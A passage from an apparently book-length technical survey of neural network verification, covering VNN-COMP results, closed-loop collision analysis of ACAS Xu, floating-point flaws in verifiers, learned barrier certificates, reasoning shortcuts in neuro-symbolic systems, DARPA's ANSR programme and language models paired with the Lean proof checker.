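With α = 0 the right-hand side is x, which can be as large as 2. With α = ½ it is (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5, just enough to prove the property. With α = 1 it is exactly 1. The verifier can tune such slopes with much the same kind of calculation used to train a network, and in this example it needs no split.

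In a large network the bounds are often still too loose. The verifier then splits the problem in two at an uncertain unit, calculates new bounds for both halves, and repeats this until it proves every piece or finds a counterexample. Graphics processors can handle many pieces at once. A verifier that stops before splitting everything is incomplete, because it may answer "unknown" about a true property. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers are usually incomplete on large networks. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that loose bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes", but that the approach works well in practice.

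Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the main track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University produced it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

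The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. Three verifiers solved all 186 problems about them within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on those where it proved the first property in the table. PyRAT, a French verifier, now takes less than three seconds on what appear to be the same problems. Faster hardware accounts for some of that gain, but surely not most of it.

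The largest network in the contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of it. The largest language models with published weights have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. The difficulty of a proof also depends on how much the input is allowed to change, and some of the VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel change.

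Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to bound. The contest's image transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties even though the designers had simplified the networks to make verification feasible. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but certifies only single attention layers, the parts that determine how much each word influences the others. In the second such layer, with changes of at most 0.001, its method certified 47.9 percent of one kind of query, while the older CROWN method certified 0.2 percent. This is real progress, but a bound on one layer gives very little information about what the model will write.

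*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that formal verification still applies only to small networks, but expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. This is plausible, given how quickly verification times for ACAS Xu fell.

### Collisions in a system with proved properties

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single run of a single network, so none of them rules out a collision. The system runs once a second, and its advice changes where the aircraft will be at the next run. For example, a network could always command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, but alternate between left and right. It would satisfy a property of the form "a turn will be commanded", but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder.

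Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft responded to commands immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. These conditions are much easier than those a real system would face, so the system should at least be safe under them.

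Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. It lists every unsafe state, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and divides these states into small cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible advisory.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and keeps the ones where the networks really would have given that advisory.
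4. It repeats this, second by second, until no earlier positions remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's operating range.

If the search ends for every cell without reaching the edge of the operating range, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If it reaches the edge, there is a complete path from an ordinary encounter to a collision. That path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer and checked the paths against the original system. They found cases in which the original networks, with no rounding, also led to collisions. When they restricted the speed of the system's own aircraft more tightly, they could prove the rounded version safe.

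This doesn't mean the earlier proofs were mistaken. Katz and colleagues had written in 2017 that somebody still needed to verify whether following the networks' advice would avoid collisions, and the networks were an early prototype. But anyone who had read "proved properties of a collision-avoidance system" as "proved that it avoids collisions" would have been badly wrong. The proofs covered only part of the system, just as the proofs for the lift left out its maintenance mode.

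Bak and Tran's approach only needs to run the networks, so their size and design hardly matter. But it depends on having few inputs, because a grid that is manageable for five quantities becomes unmanageable for the thousands of pixels in a camera image.

Other verifiers, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich and NNV from Vanderbilt University, calculate forwards in time. They can compute a set containing every command a network might give, work out every state a vehicle could then reach, and feed those states back to the network. This can show that a car keeps a safe distance for a certain time. Each set has to be slightly larger than the true one so that it leaves nothing out, and the excess can accumulate from step to step, so long journeys are harder to verify than short ones.

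### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Verifiers usually model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In the common double-precision format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes out as 1. A network performs millions of such operations. If a verifier proves that the score for "stop sign" always exceeds the score for "speed limit", but only by a billionth, rounding in the actual network may reverse the order.

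Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that people can systematically exploit floating-point error in neural network verification. They took a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust and searched efficiently for counterexamples. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding errors to craft networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier calculated.

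The machine that runs the network also matters. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different totals. A malicious designer can build a network that detects this difference and reverses its answers on only one kind of machine. A verifier may correctly prove that such a network is robust in exact arithmetic, but the proof would not cover how it behaves on the customer's machine.

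How much rounding error matters depends on who supplied the network. An honest developer can ask the verifier to prove that the correct score exceeds the others by a hundredth rather than a billionth, and ordinary rounding will then rarely change the result. That precaution doesn't stop a supplier who designs the network to pass the check. Certifying other people's networks therefore requires a verifier that accounts for the arithmetic of the deployed system.

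Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and in 2026 eight of the thirteen entries gave at least one wrong answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The winner gave one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck gave none, which is impressive for a program written mostly by an AI. Some of the errors were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. The worst entry had 955 errors, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

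The true number of false proofs may be higher. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that nobody knows the right answer to most contest problems, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample. In 2026 a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a fault, since it gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The people who set the transformer problems had removed nearly all those with counterexamples that a standard attack could find, and they warn that the set may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

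Another entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if they look safe, without attempting a proof. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the ACAS Xu networks it answered "holds" 115 times and was never penalised. The contest therefore measures how often a verifier's answers are right, whether or not it has proved them.

Rounding made it hard for the organisers to define a right answer. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two programs could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other "refuted" it. Since 2026, only an exact counterexample can overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in a case very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of how the network runs.

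### Proofs that a second program can check

Users would not have to trust a verifier if it supplied a proof that a simpler program could check. Anyone can already check a counterexample by running the network on it. To prove that a property holds, the verifier would have to record how it split the problem and why each piece satisfies the property. For f(x) ≤ 1.5, the record needs only two entries: if x ≤ 1, then f(x) = x ≤ 1, and if x ≥ 1, then f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. A checker confirms that the two pieces cover the whole region and then does some exact arithmetic. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split.

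Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs among their plans in 2017, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and they could not guarantee that it was sound. NeuralSAT's developers, among others, have since published work on generating and checking such proofs. The contest doesn't require them yet, though its organisers call this a longer-term goal. The difficulty is that a problem needing a million splits can need a proof with a million entries. A checkable proof would guard against most bugs in verifiers, but not against a processor that adds numbers in an unexpected order, unless the proof covers that arithmetic too.

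### Learned certificates

For a machine that runs indefinitely, engineers need a proof that doesn't follow it second by second. One way to get this is a barrier function, which gives each state s a number B(s) such that:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 in every state in which the machine may start.
2. B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0 now, then B is still ≤ 0 at the next moment.

Together these imply that the machine never becomes unsafe, however long it runs, because it starts at or below zero and can never cross.

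The car approaching a wall was recoverable if its speed v, distance d and strongest braking a satisfied v² ≤ 2ad. That condition already supplies a barrier function:

B = v² − 2ad.

At the wall d is 0, so B is positive if the car is still moving. Under full braking, every metre reduces both v² and 2ad by 2a, so B stays the same. A car that starts full braking with B ≤ 0 therefore cannot still be moving when it reaches the wall.

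Nobody can write down such a formula for most machines with neural controllers. Researchers therefore train a second network to act as the barrier function, or the similar Lyapunov function, then use a verifier to check the conditions. The guarantee rests on this check, so it doesn't matter that the second network came from training. If the check fails, the counterexample shows where to train the network further.

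The check has to cover every state rather than a small region around one example, and it has to include the controller and the machine's physics, so the certificates in VNN-COMP are small. In one set, the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and describe control tasks with two to six variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, and half of the certificates were invalid. Another set concerns the stability of a simple quadrotor, and two verifiers solved all 80 problems.

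To keep the mathematics simple, the quadrotor problems replace the equations of flight with another small network trained to approximate them. The theorems are therefore about the approximation. Applying them to a real quadrotor would still require bounds on the difference between that network and the equations, and between the equations and how the quadrotor flies in wind.

### Small changes to an image, and pedestrians

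Researchers could write the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For images, most proofs concern robustness to small changes. Given a labelled photograph x, the property is that the network gives the same label to every image x′ in which each pixel value differs from x by at most ε. This property is precise and works for any photograph, and a verifier can use it without information about what is in the picture.

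Provable robustness is also hard to achieve. One contest problem set uses networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ε at 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness range, the more provably robust of the two networks classified 57 percent of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer robust for only 35 percent. Ordinary networks classify over 95 percent of these images correctly, but without such proofs. For a set of traffic-sign networks, no entrant in the 2026 contest proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

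Robustness is much less than people want from a camera system. It doesn't cover photographs that nobody has labelled. Darkening a bright image by 10 percent takes it outside the region the proof covers, and shifting an image a few pixels to the left usually does too. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can still be robust, because it can give the same wrong answer for every image in the region.

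The requirement that matters for a car is something like "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian". No one can define the set of images that show a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. It would have to include images of people in wheelchairs, people in fog, and people half hidden behind a van, but exclude an image of a bus with a person on a poster. If engineers could define that set precisely enough for a verifier, they could detect pedestrians with the definition and would hardly need the network.

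Researchers have tried to specify a network's inputs by describing the scene instead of the pixels. In one contest problem, a generator network takes a distance and four other numbers and produces an image of a car at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the original distance. This replaces thousands of pixels with five meaningful inputs. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and whether those resemble real roads is an empirical question.

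Another problem set uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms, so the verifier can check what happens when the camera moves. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a four-thousandth of a degree of rotation.

Networks that process language present the same problem. The safeNLP problems concern small networks that recognise, for example, a user asking whether a chatbot is human. Their designers took a sentence, generated misspellings and paraphrases of it, converted these to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then checks whether the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. Both results are hard to interpret, because the box can contain points that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. *Evaluating and Improving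 the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve a text's meaning.

A developer can write a rule in words, such as "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake", and let a network decide when "pedestrian" applies, instead of describing pedestrians in pixels. This makes the rule easy to state and to prove things about, but any guarantee about real pedestrians depends on whether the network has learned to recognize them correctly.

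## Networks that supply concepts to a logic program, 2018–2026

In one widely studied hybrid design, a neural network turns an image into concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". A logic program then turns the concepts into a decision, using rules such as "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop".

The training set usually contains only images and the correct decisions, with no labels for the concepts, so the network has to learn from these what "pedestrian" refers to. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the link between each symbol and the thing it names, called its grounding, then depends on the training procedure.

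### Adding handwritten digits

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018. It builds on ProbLog, a probabilistic version of the logic programming language Prolog. In its standard demonstration, the network receives two images of handwritten digits, and the only label is the sum of the digits.

Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5, with the label 9. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 4 and 0.2 of being a 9. It gives the second 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 0. The logic program looks for every pair of digits that adds up to 9, and adds their probabilities:

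P(sum is 9) = P(4 and 5) + P(9 and 0) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise this number. The pair 4 and 5 contributes nearly all of it, so training mostly raises the probabilities the network assigns to 4 for one image and 5 for the other, although neither image is labeled.

In the same calculation for driving, if the network assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the probability that the car should stop for at least one of them is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Each additional yes-or-no concept can double the number of combinations, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a more compact form. This often helps, but the compiled form can still become enormous.

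### Rules in force and rules as penalties

DeepProbLog consults the rules whenever it runs, so it gives a decision that contradicts them a probability of exactly zero. Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues also introduced in 2018, uses the rules only in training. The network outputs both the concepts and the decision, and pays a penalty of

−log P(the concepts agree with the rules and the right decision).

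In the driving example, the penalty for an image labelled "stop" would be −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If the network had given the pedestrian and the red light probabilities of only 0.1 each, the penalty would be about 1.66. Training minimises the ordinary error plus a multiple of this penalty. After training, engineers discard the rules and use the network on its own.

This makes the finished system smaller and faster, but nothing prevents it from reporting a red light and driving on. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that a network may break the rules on new images even if its penalty has fallen to zero by the end of training. Marra and colleagues, in a paper from a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, also distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Only enforcement can support a guarantee, because a penalty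 allows compliance to be traded against other training objectives.

### The promise

Marconato and colleagues describe the promise of these systems as reliability and trustworthiness "by making all decisions traceable to interpretable, well-defined concepts". They list four benefits: the systems handle raw images as well as ordinary networks do, their decisions comply with the rules, engineers can reuse the learned concepts in other tasks, and users can read the reasons for a decision.

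In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that combining learning with formal reasoning is crucial to developing "reliable, efficient and, ultimately, trustworthy systems". They also rank assurances from weakest to strongest, starting with networks trained without any requirements, then rules that act as soft or hard constraints, and finally networks whose design makes a violation impossible.

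Emile van Krieken and Antonio Vergari co-wrote both papers, which are dated one day apart in August 2026. Their paper with Marconato is largely about why reusable concepts and readable reasons so often fail to appear.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers noticed as early as 2018 that a network could give right answers while using its symbols wrongly. In 2023 Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini formally analyzed this problem, by then known as a reasoning shortcut.

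In a small version of digit addition, a network can misread digits and still get every training answer right. The training data contain four kinds of sum: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine the meanings of 0 and 1, but the other two do not determine the meanings of 2, 3 and 4. A network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. It would then compute 2 + 3 as 3 + 2 = 5, and 2 + 4 as 3 + 3 = 6. Given 3 + 4, it would compute 2 + 3 and answer 5 instead of 7.

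More varied data would help here, since one example of 2 + 2 = 4 rules out every wrong reading. For the driving rule, more varied data of the same kind do not help. Even if the training set contains all four kinds of scene (neither a pedestrian nor a red light, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both), the network can still translate each kind into any of the four combinations of concepts that gives the right decision.

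- The scene with neither must stay "neither", because only that combination lets the car go.
- Each of the three other scenes may become any of the three combinations that make the car stop.

There are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible translations, and only one is intended. In general, if M combinations lead to the same decision, they contribute a factor of M^M. If the rule also required a green light before the car could go, seven of the eight combinations would mean "stop", and there would be 7^7 = 823,543 translations.

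All of them drive perfectly under the original rule. KBANN's units could drift from their intended meanings in the same way, because training corrected them only through the final answer. Here the rules are fixed and correct, and the error is entirely in how the network maps its inputs to the concepts in those rules.

### What happens when the rule changes

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an ambulance reuses the network. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian. The table compares the intended network with one that labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and with one that swaps the two labels.

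| Scene | Ordinary rule, all three networks | Emergency, intended network | Emergency, everything is a "red light" | Emergency, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | Go | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop |

Of the 27 translations, only 4 make every emergency decision correctly, and 15 send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Training may favour some translations over others, so these counts are not probabilities. But the original test results would not have distinguished the 4 from the 15.

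The error also makes the explanations wrong. With the network that reports everything as a red light, the car correctly stops when a pedestrian steps out, but the explanation is "red light." An engineer who reads the explanation beside the image would notice the mistake, but one who reads only a log of decisions and reasons would find the explanation plausible.

Proofs stated over concepts do not solve this problem either. A verifier can prove from the ambulance's rules that the vehicle stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, even in an emergency. The theorem holds for all 27 networks, including those that drive at people. For the network that never reports a pedestrian, it is vacuously true. The lift with tape over its door switch had the same fault, but in that case someone could find the tape. A shield that takes its concepts from such a network inherits the error.

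Marconato and colleagues stress that a network with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without, and that its decisions still comply with the rules. A company that needs only correct decisions, on the kinds of scene in its training data, can ignore shortcuts. But shortcuts undermine reuse, explanation and verification, which are much of the reason for choosing this design over an ordinary network.

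### How often shortcuts occur

The clearest measurement comes from *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), who trained a network on pairs of images, each showing 0 or 1. The pairs were labelled only by whether the two digits differed, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still answers perfectly. All 20 training runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 of them learned the swapped digits, about as many as would be expected by chance.

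Nobody has a comparable figure for systems in use, and Marconato and colleagues say one is difficult to estimate. But they cite many experiments in which ordinary training produced shortcuts.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) counted the shortcuts permitted by eight tasks from a standard set of benchmarks. They counted all wrong assignments of meanings to the network's outputs, and then only those that use each meaning exactly once. They also tested two automatic repair methods, which try to remove the shortcuts by specifying the meaning of one output at a time.

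| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts using each meaning once | Meanings fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (shapes) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 | About 7, in 80% of random attempts |
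| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Not achieved |

Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight invented examples for the shape and driving tasks, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts. But the arithmetic in the digit tasks constrains what each symbol can mean more than a driving rule does, because a driving rule treats many different reasons for stopping alike. Removing the shortcuts in BDD-OIA meant fixing the meanings of all 21 outputs, so the rules played no part in determining them.

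### When the labels settle the meanings

A task has no shortcuts if each final answer can come from only one combination of concepts. For two yes-or-no concepts A and B, each worth 1 or 0, the answer 2A + B takes a different value for each combination, so a network that always gives the right answer must also identify both concepts correctly. Three of the four combinations make "A or B" true, so a network can answer that correctly with the wrong concepts.

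Most useful rules lose information, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied tasks in which one network reads each image separately. They proved that reducing errors in the answers also reduces errors in the concepts if the rule gives a different answer for each symbol paired with itself. Full digit addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. Judging whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are the same does not, because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. A network can therefore misread every digit in that task and still get every answer right.

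Even where the theorem applies, its bound on the concept errors for two images shrinks only like the square root of the errors in the answers. The theorem also depends on the network reading the images separately. If one network reads both at once, it can output the digits in the wrong order without changing their sum. A street scene shows pedestrians and traffic lights in a single image, so somebody has to supply boxes around the objects, or a program has to estimate them.

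Takemura and colleagues show that a test that swaps the meanings of each pair of symbols and checks whether the rules still hold can miss shortcuts. Suppose the only rules are that image B shows the number after image A's, and image C the number after image B's, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. If the images really show 0, 1 and 2, swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but reading the images as 1, 2 and 0 breaks none.

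They proved that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. If a task has a shortcut, one wrong assignment of meanings is enough to prove it, and a computer can check that assignment quickly. But no known method can always show quickly that a task has none. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still, and finding the smallest set of additions that removes them is NP-hard.

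These results describe the worst case. On the benchmarks, the search took about half a second even for tasks with 21 outputs, and it could stop as soon as it found one alternative. A more serious limitation is that the check examines only the rules and examples, so it can show that a task permits a shortcut but not whether a particular network has learned it.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to have people label concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights, in some of the images. Marconato and colleagues report that this excluded every shortcut on arithmetic and shape benchmarks, but not on BDD-OIA. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, about two million for 21 yes-or-no concepts. A variant that needs fewer labels gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new images by their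 similarity to these. It succeeded and failed on the same benchmarks. Developers can also have a large pretrained model supply the labels, but the network's concept of "pedestrian" then depends on how that model applies the label.

A few well-chosen labels are sometimes enough to determine the rest. Takemura and colleagues consider four images that show the digits 0 to 3 once each, where two pairs of images each add up to 3. Eight assignments of digits to images fit these rules, and asking a person to label two of the images is enough to identify the right one.

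Training the network on the ordinary and emergency driving rules together would reduce the 27 translations to 4. This requires another set of labels, and it is hard to tell which tasks will be enough to rule out every unintended reading. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that has seen only two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. They write that labels for both the sum and the product leave only the intended reading. But a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 for the sum and 20 for the product, so this appears to be a mistake. Adding a third label, for whether the first digit is larger, would exclude the swap. Since specialists apparently missed a shortcut among four digits, a developer should not rely on checking a driving system with 21 concepts by eye.

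Developers can add a rule that separates two concepts, for example that a red light and a green light never appear together. If the data include scenes with a pedestrian beside a green light, a network that calls pedestrians red lights would then break the rule. This remedy needs no new labels, but an expert must find a rule that is both true and useful. It is impossible for digit addition because the rules of arithmetic are fixed. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for it.

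A network could instead express uncertainty about which of two readings is right. For an image of a 1 beside a 0, labelled only "different", it should give probability 0.5 to "1 and 0" and 0.5 to "0 and 1". Most systems cannot do this because they treat the concepts as independent once the image is given. If each digit separately has an even chance of being 0 or 1, all four pairs get probability 0.25, including "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", so the wrong answer, "same", gets probability 0.5. To answer correctly, the system has to give one reading a very high probability, whether or not that reading is right.

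Van Krieken and colleagues proved that models with this independence assumption can represent uncertainty between shortcuts only in extremely rare cases. They also trained a network that assigned a probability to each pair of digits as a whole. With a suitable training objective, it answered correctly and split its probability evenly between the two readings.

BEARS gets a similar effect by training five to ten networks in a way that makes them tend to find different shortcuts. If the networks agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians, their average gives high confidence for green lights and low confidence for pedestrians. The later method NeSyDM needs only one network, which fills in the concepts step by step, and Marconato and colleagues report that it performs as well as BEARS or better. Both methods take more computing, and neither removes a shortcut. However, their results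 can be used to choose which concepts people should label, and in experiments this reduced the number of labels needed.

Each remedy therefore brings back some of the work that the design was supposed to save. For a safety-critical system, it is probably worth labeling the few most important concepts and using a model that can indicate its uncertainty about the others.

### DARPA's ANSR programme

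In its 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, DARPA asked for algorithms that closely combine learning from data with symbolic reasoning. It expected the resulting systems to be robust and assured, and therefore trustworthy. It defined a trustworthy system as one that withstands disturbances and attacks, has an assurance framework that gathers evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably with respect to a specification.

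In the call, DARPA explained why it was not satisfied with its earlier programme, Assured Autonomy. Run-time monitors kept machines safe, but a brittle network triggered the fallback so often that the machine could not complete its mission. Retraining was the only way to repair the network, and it was not guaranteed to remove the defect. DARPA also cited Cyc as evidence that hand-written knowledge was not enough either. It hypothesised that networks failed partly because they could not use background knowledge, and that hybrids would generalise better and supply evidence for assurance.

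Early studies reported some favorable results. In one, a system that learned small, verifiable programs did not crash in an environment new to it. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were, and in several cases accuracy was 30 to 40 percent above the baseline.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the teams and the tester, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The program was planned in three phases, starting in gaming environments and ending with a live exercise in which an autonomous system would carry out a full reconnaissance mission. In an interim evaluation in the first phase, single drones searched simulated cities for particular people or vehicles. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes the simulator, which could add snow, fog, wind and foliage and change the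 time of day. Testers also attacked the algorithms.

One system from the programme, *NEUSIS* (2024), uses short descriptions such as "a red SUV vehicle" to search for targets while avoiding forbidden zones. It found targets more often, located them more accurately and flew more efficiently than a strong modular baseline. These results are good evidence that the design can perform well in simulation, but weaker evidence for assurance, because they do not show that the system's symbols keep their meanings in a real city or that a proof about those symbols would apply there.

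*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), a drone-landing system with a similar design, uses a network to divide an image into regions, builds a symbolic map of the scene, and applies rules that people can edit without retraining the network. Over 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials with the real onboard hardware in the loop, it assessed landing sites more robustly than small purely learned systems did. Its designers name wrong concepts as the main limitation, since errors in dividing the image carry over into the reasoning. These are ordinary perception errors rather than shortcuts, because the network was used to recognise things and did not have to learn what the symbols meant from the rules. The logic cannot correct either kind of error if the wrong concept is consistent with its rules.

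### The defenders' case

Marra and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They name shared meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required. They also describe a more extreme shortcut, in which a network can read every image as 0 if the only requirement is that the digits read from two images add up to the digit read from a third.

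They defend the approach by arguing that people often mistake the faults of particular systems for faults of the whole. One example is the assumption that concepts are independent. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can combine them so that concepts depend on one another, and other systems represent such dependence directly. Van Krieken and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2025 that DeepProbLog's language can express dependence, but added that in practice, especially on shared benchmarks, developers use a fixed program without the additions this requires. Both sides are right, so developers should stop assuming independence where shortcuts are possible.

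Marra and colleagues also reject the claim that these methods cannot scale. Exact calculation can be intractable, but approximate methods have handled protein-design problems with several thousand interacting amino acids. The researchers acknowledge that approximation can weaken a guarantee. The symbolic part also does not have to be a smooth function that backpropagation can pass through, so developers can use existing solvers, some of which handle problems with millions of variables.

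Marra and colleagues cite positive evidence mostly from structured tasks. Hybrids trained on short additions did better than purely neural systems on longer ones, and hybrids trained on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few disks did better than them with more disks. Marra and colleagues also value the hybrids' explanations, because a user can find a wrong concept, correct it and get a better decision. But they caution that such an explanation faithfully shows how the logic used the symbols, not how the network arrived at them.

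Their strongest examples avoid most of the grounding problem. In protein design, a rule may limit how often a certain amino acid appears. The network outputs a sequence of named amino acids, so a program can count them without recognising anything in an image. Similarly, a mathematical proof written in a formal language already contains every symbol the checker needs.

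## Language models joined to solvers and proof checkers, 2023–2026

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. It can write fluently about almost anything, but some of what it writes is false. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) blamed this on training models to produce plausible rather than correct text. They proposed joining language models to a system like Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense.

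They suggested five ways to combine Cyc with a language model. Cyc could reject the model's false statements, supply true ones for its training, draw further conclusions from its output, and give reasons with sources. The language model could translate English into CycL, Cyc's logical language, a job people had done by hand for decades.

The Cyc team had tried the translation step with GPT-3, asking it to express in CycL whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The answer amazed the team at first glance, but the formula represented the date as touching the object and had no term for "you". Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such garbled formulas more easily than it could translate English unaided.

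Even with perfect translations, Cyc could not have guaranteed that a conclusion was correct. Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default, so it weighs arguments for and against a conclusion instead of proving it. Lenat wrote in a footnote that his team had switched off Cyc's general theorem prover about ten years earlier because more than a million queries in a row had timed out. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations.

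Nobody seems to have built the full combination. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc proprietary and complex, and describes its reception outside its own company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. Developers instead joined language models to logic solvers and proof checkers that cover only a narrow domain, such as a library of mathematics or one airline's refund rules. How much such a check can guarantee depends mostly on whether the task is originally written in a formal language or in ordinary English.

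### How a model and Lean produce a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A language model and Lean then work in a loop:

1. The model proposes a proof. It writes the numbers as 2j and 2k, and wrongly gives their sum as 2jk.
2. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program checks each one. It can't confirm that 2j + 2k = 2jk, so it rejects the proof and reports which step failed.
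3. The model reads the error message and tries 2(j + k).
4. Lean accepts every step, and the loop ends.

The model may fail thousands of times before the proof checker's core accepts a proof. If the core is sound, it never accepts a false proof, so even an unreliable network can produce a reliable theorem. McCarthy's reason for not worrying much about proof checkers applies here too, since a great many people use and scrutinise the same small program.

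In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the contestants had.

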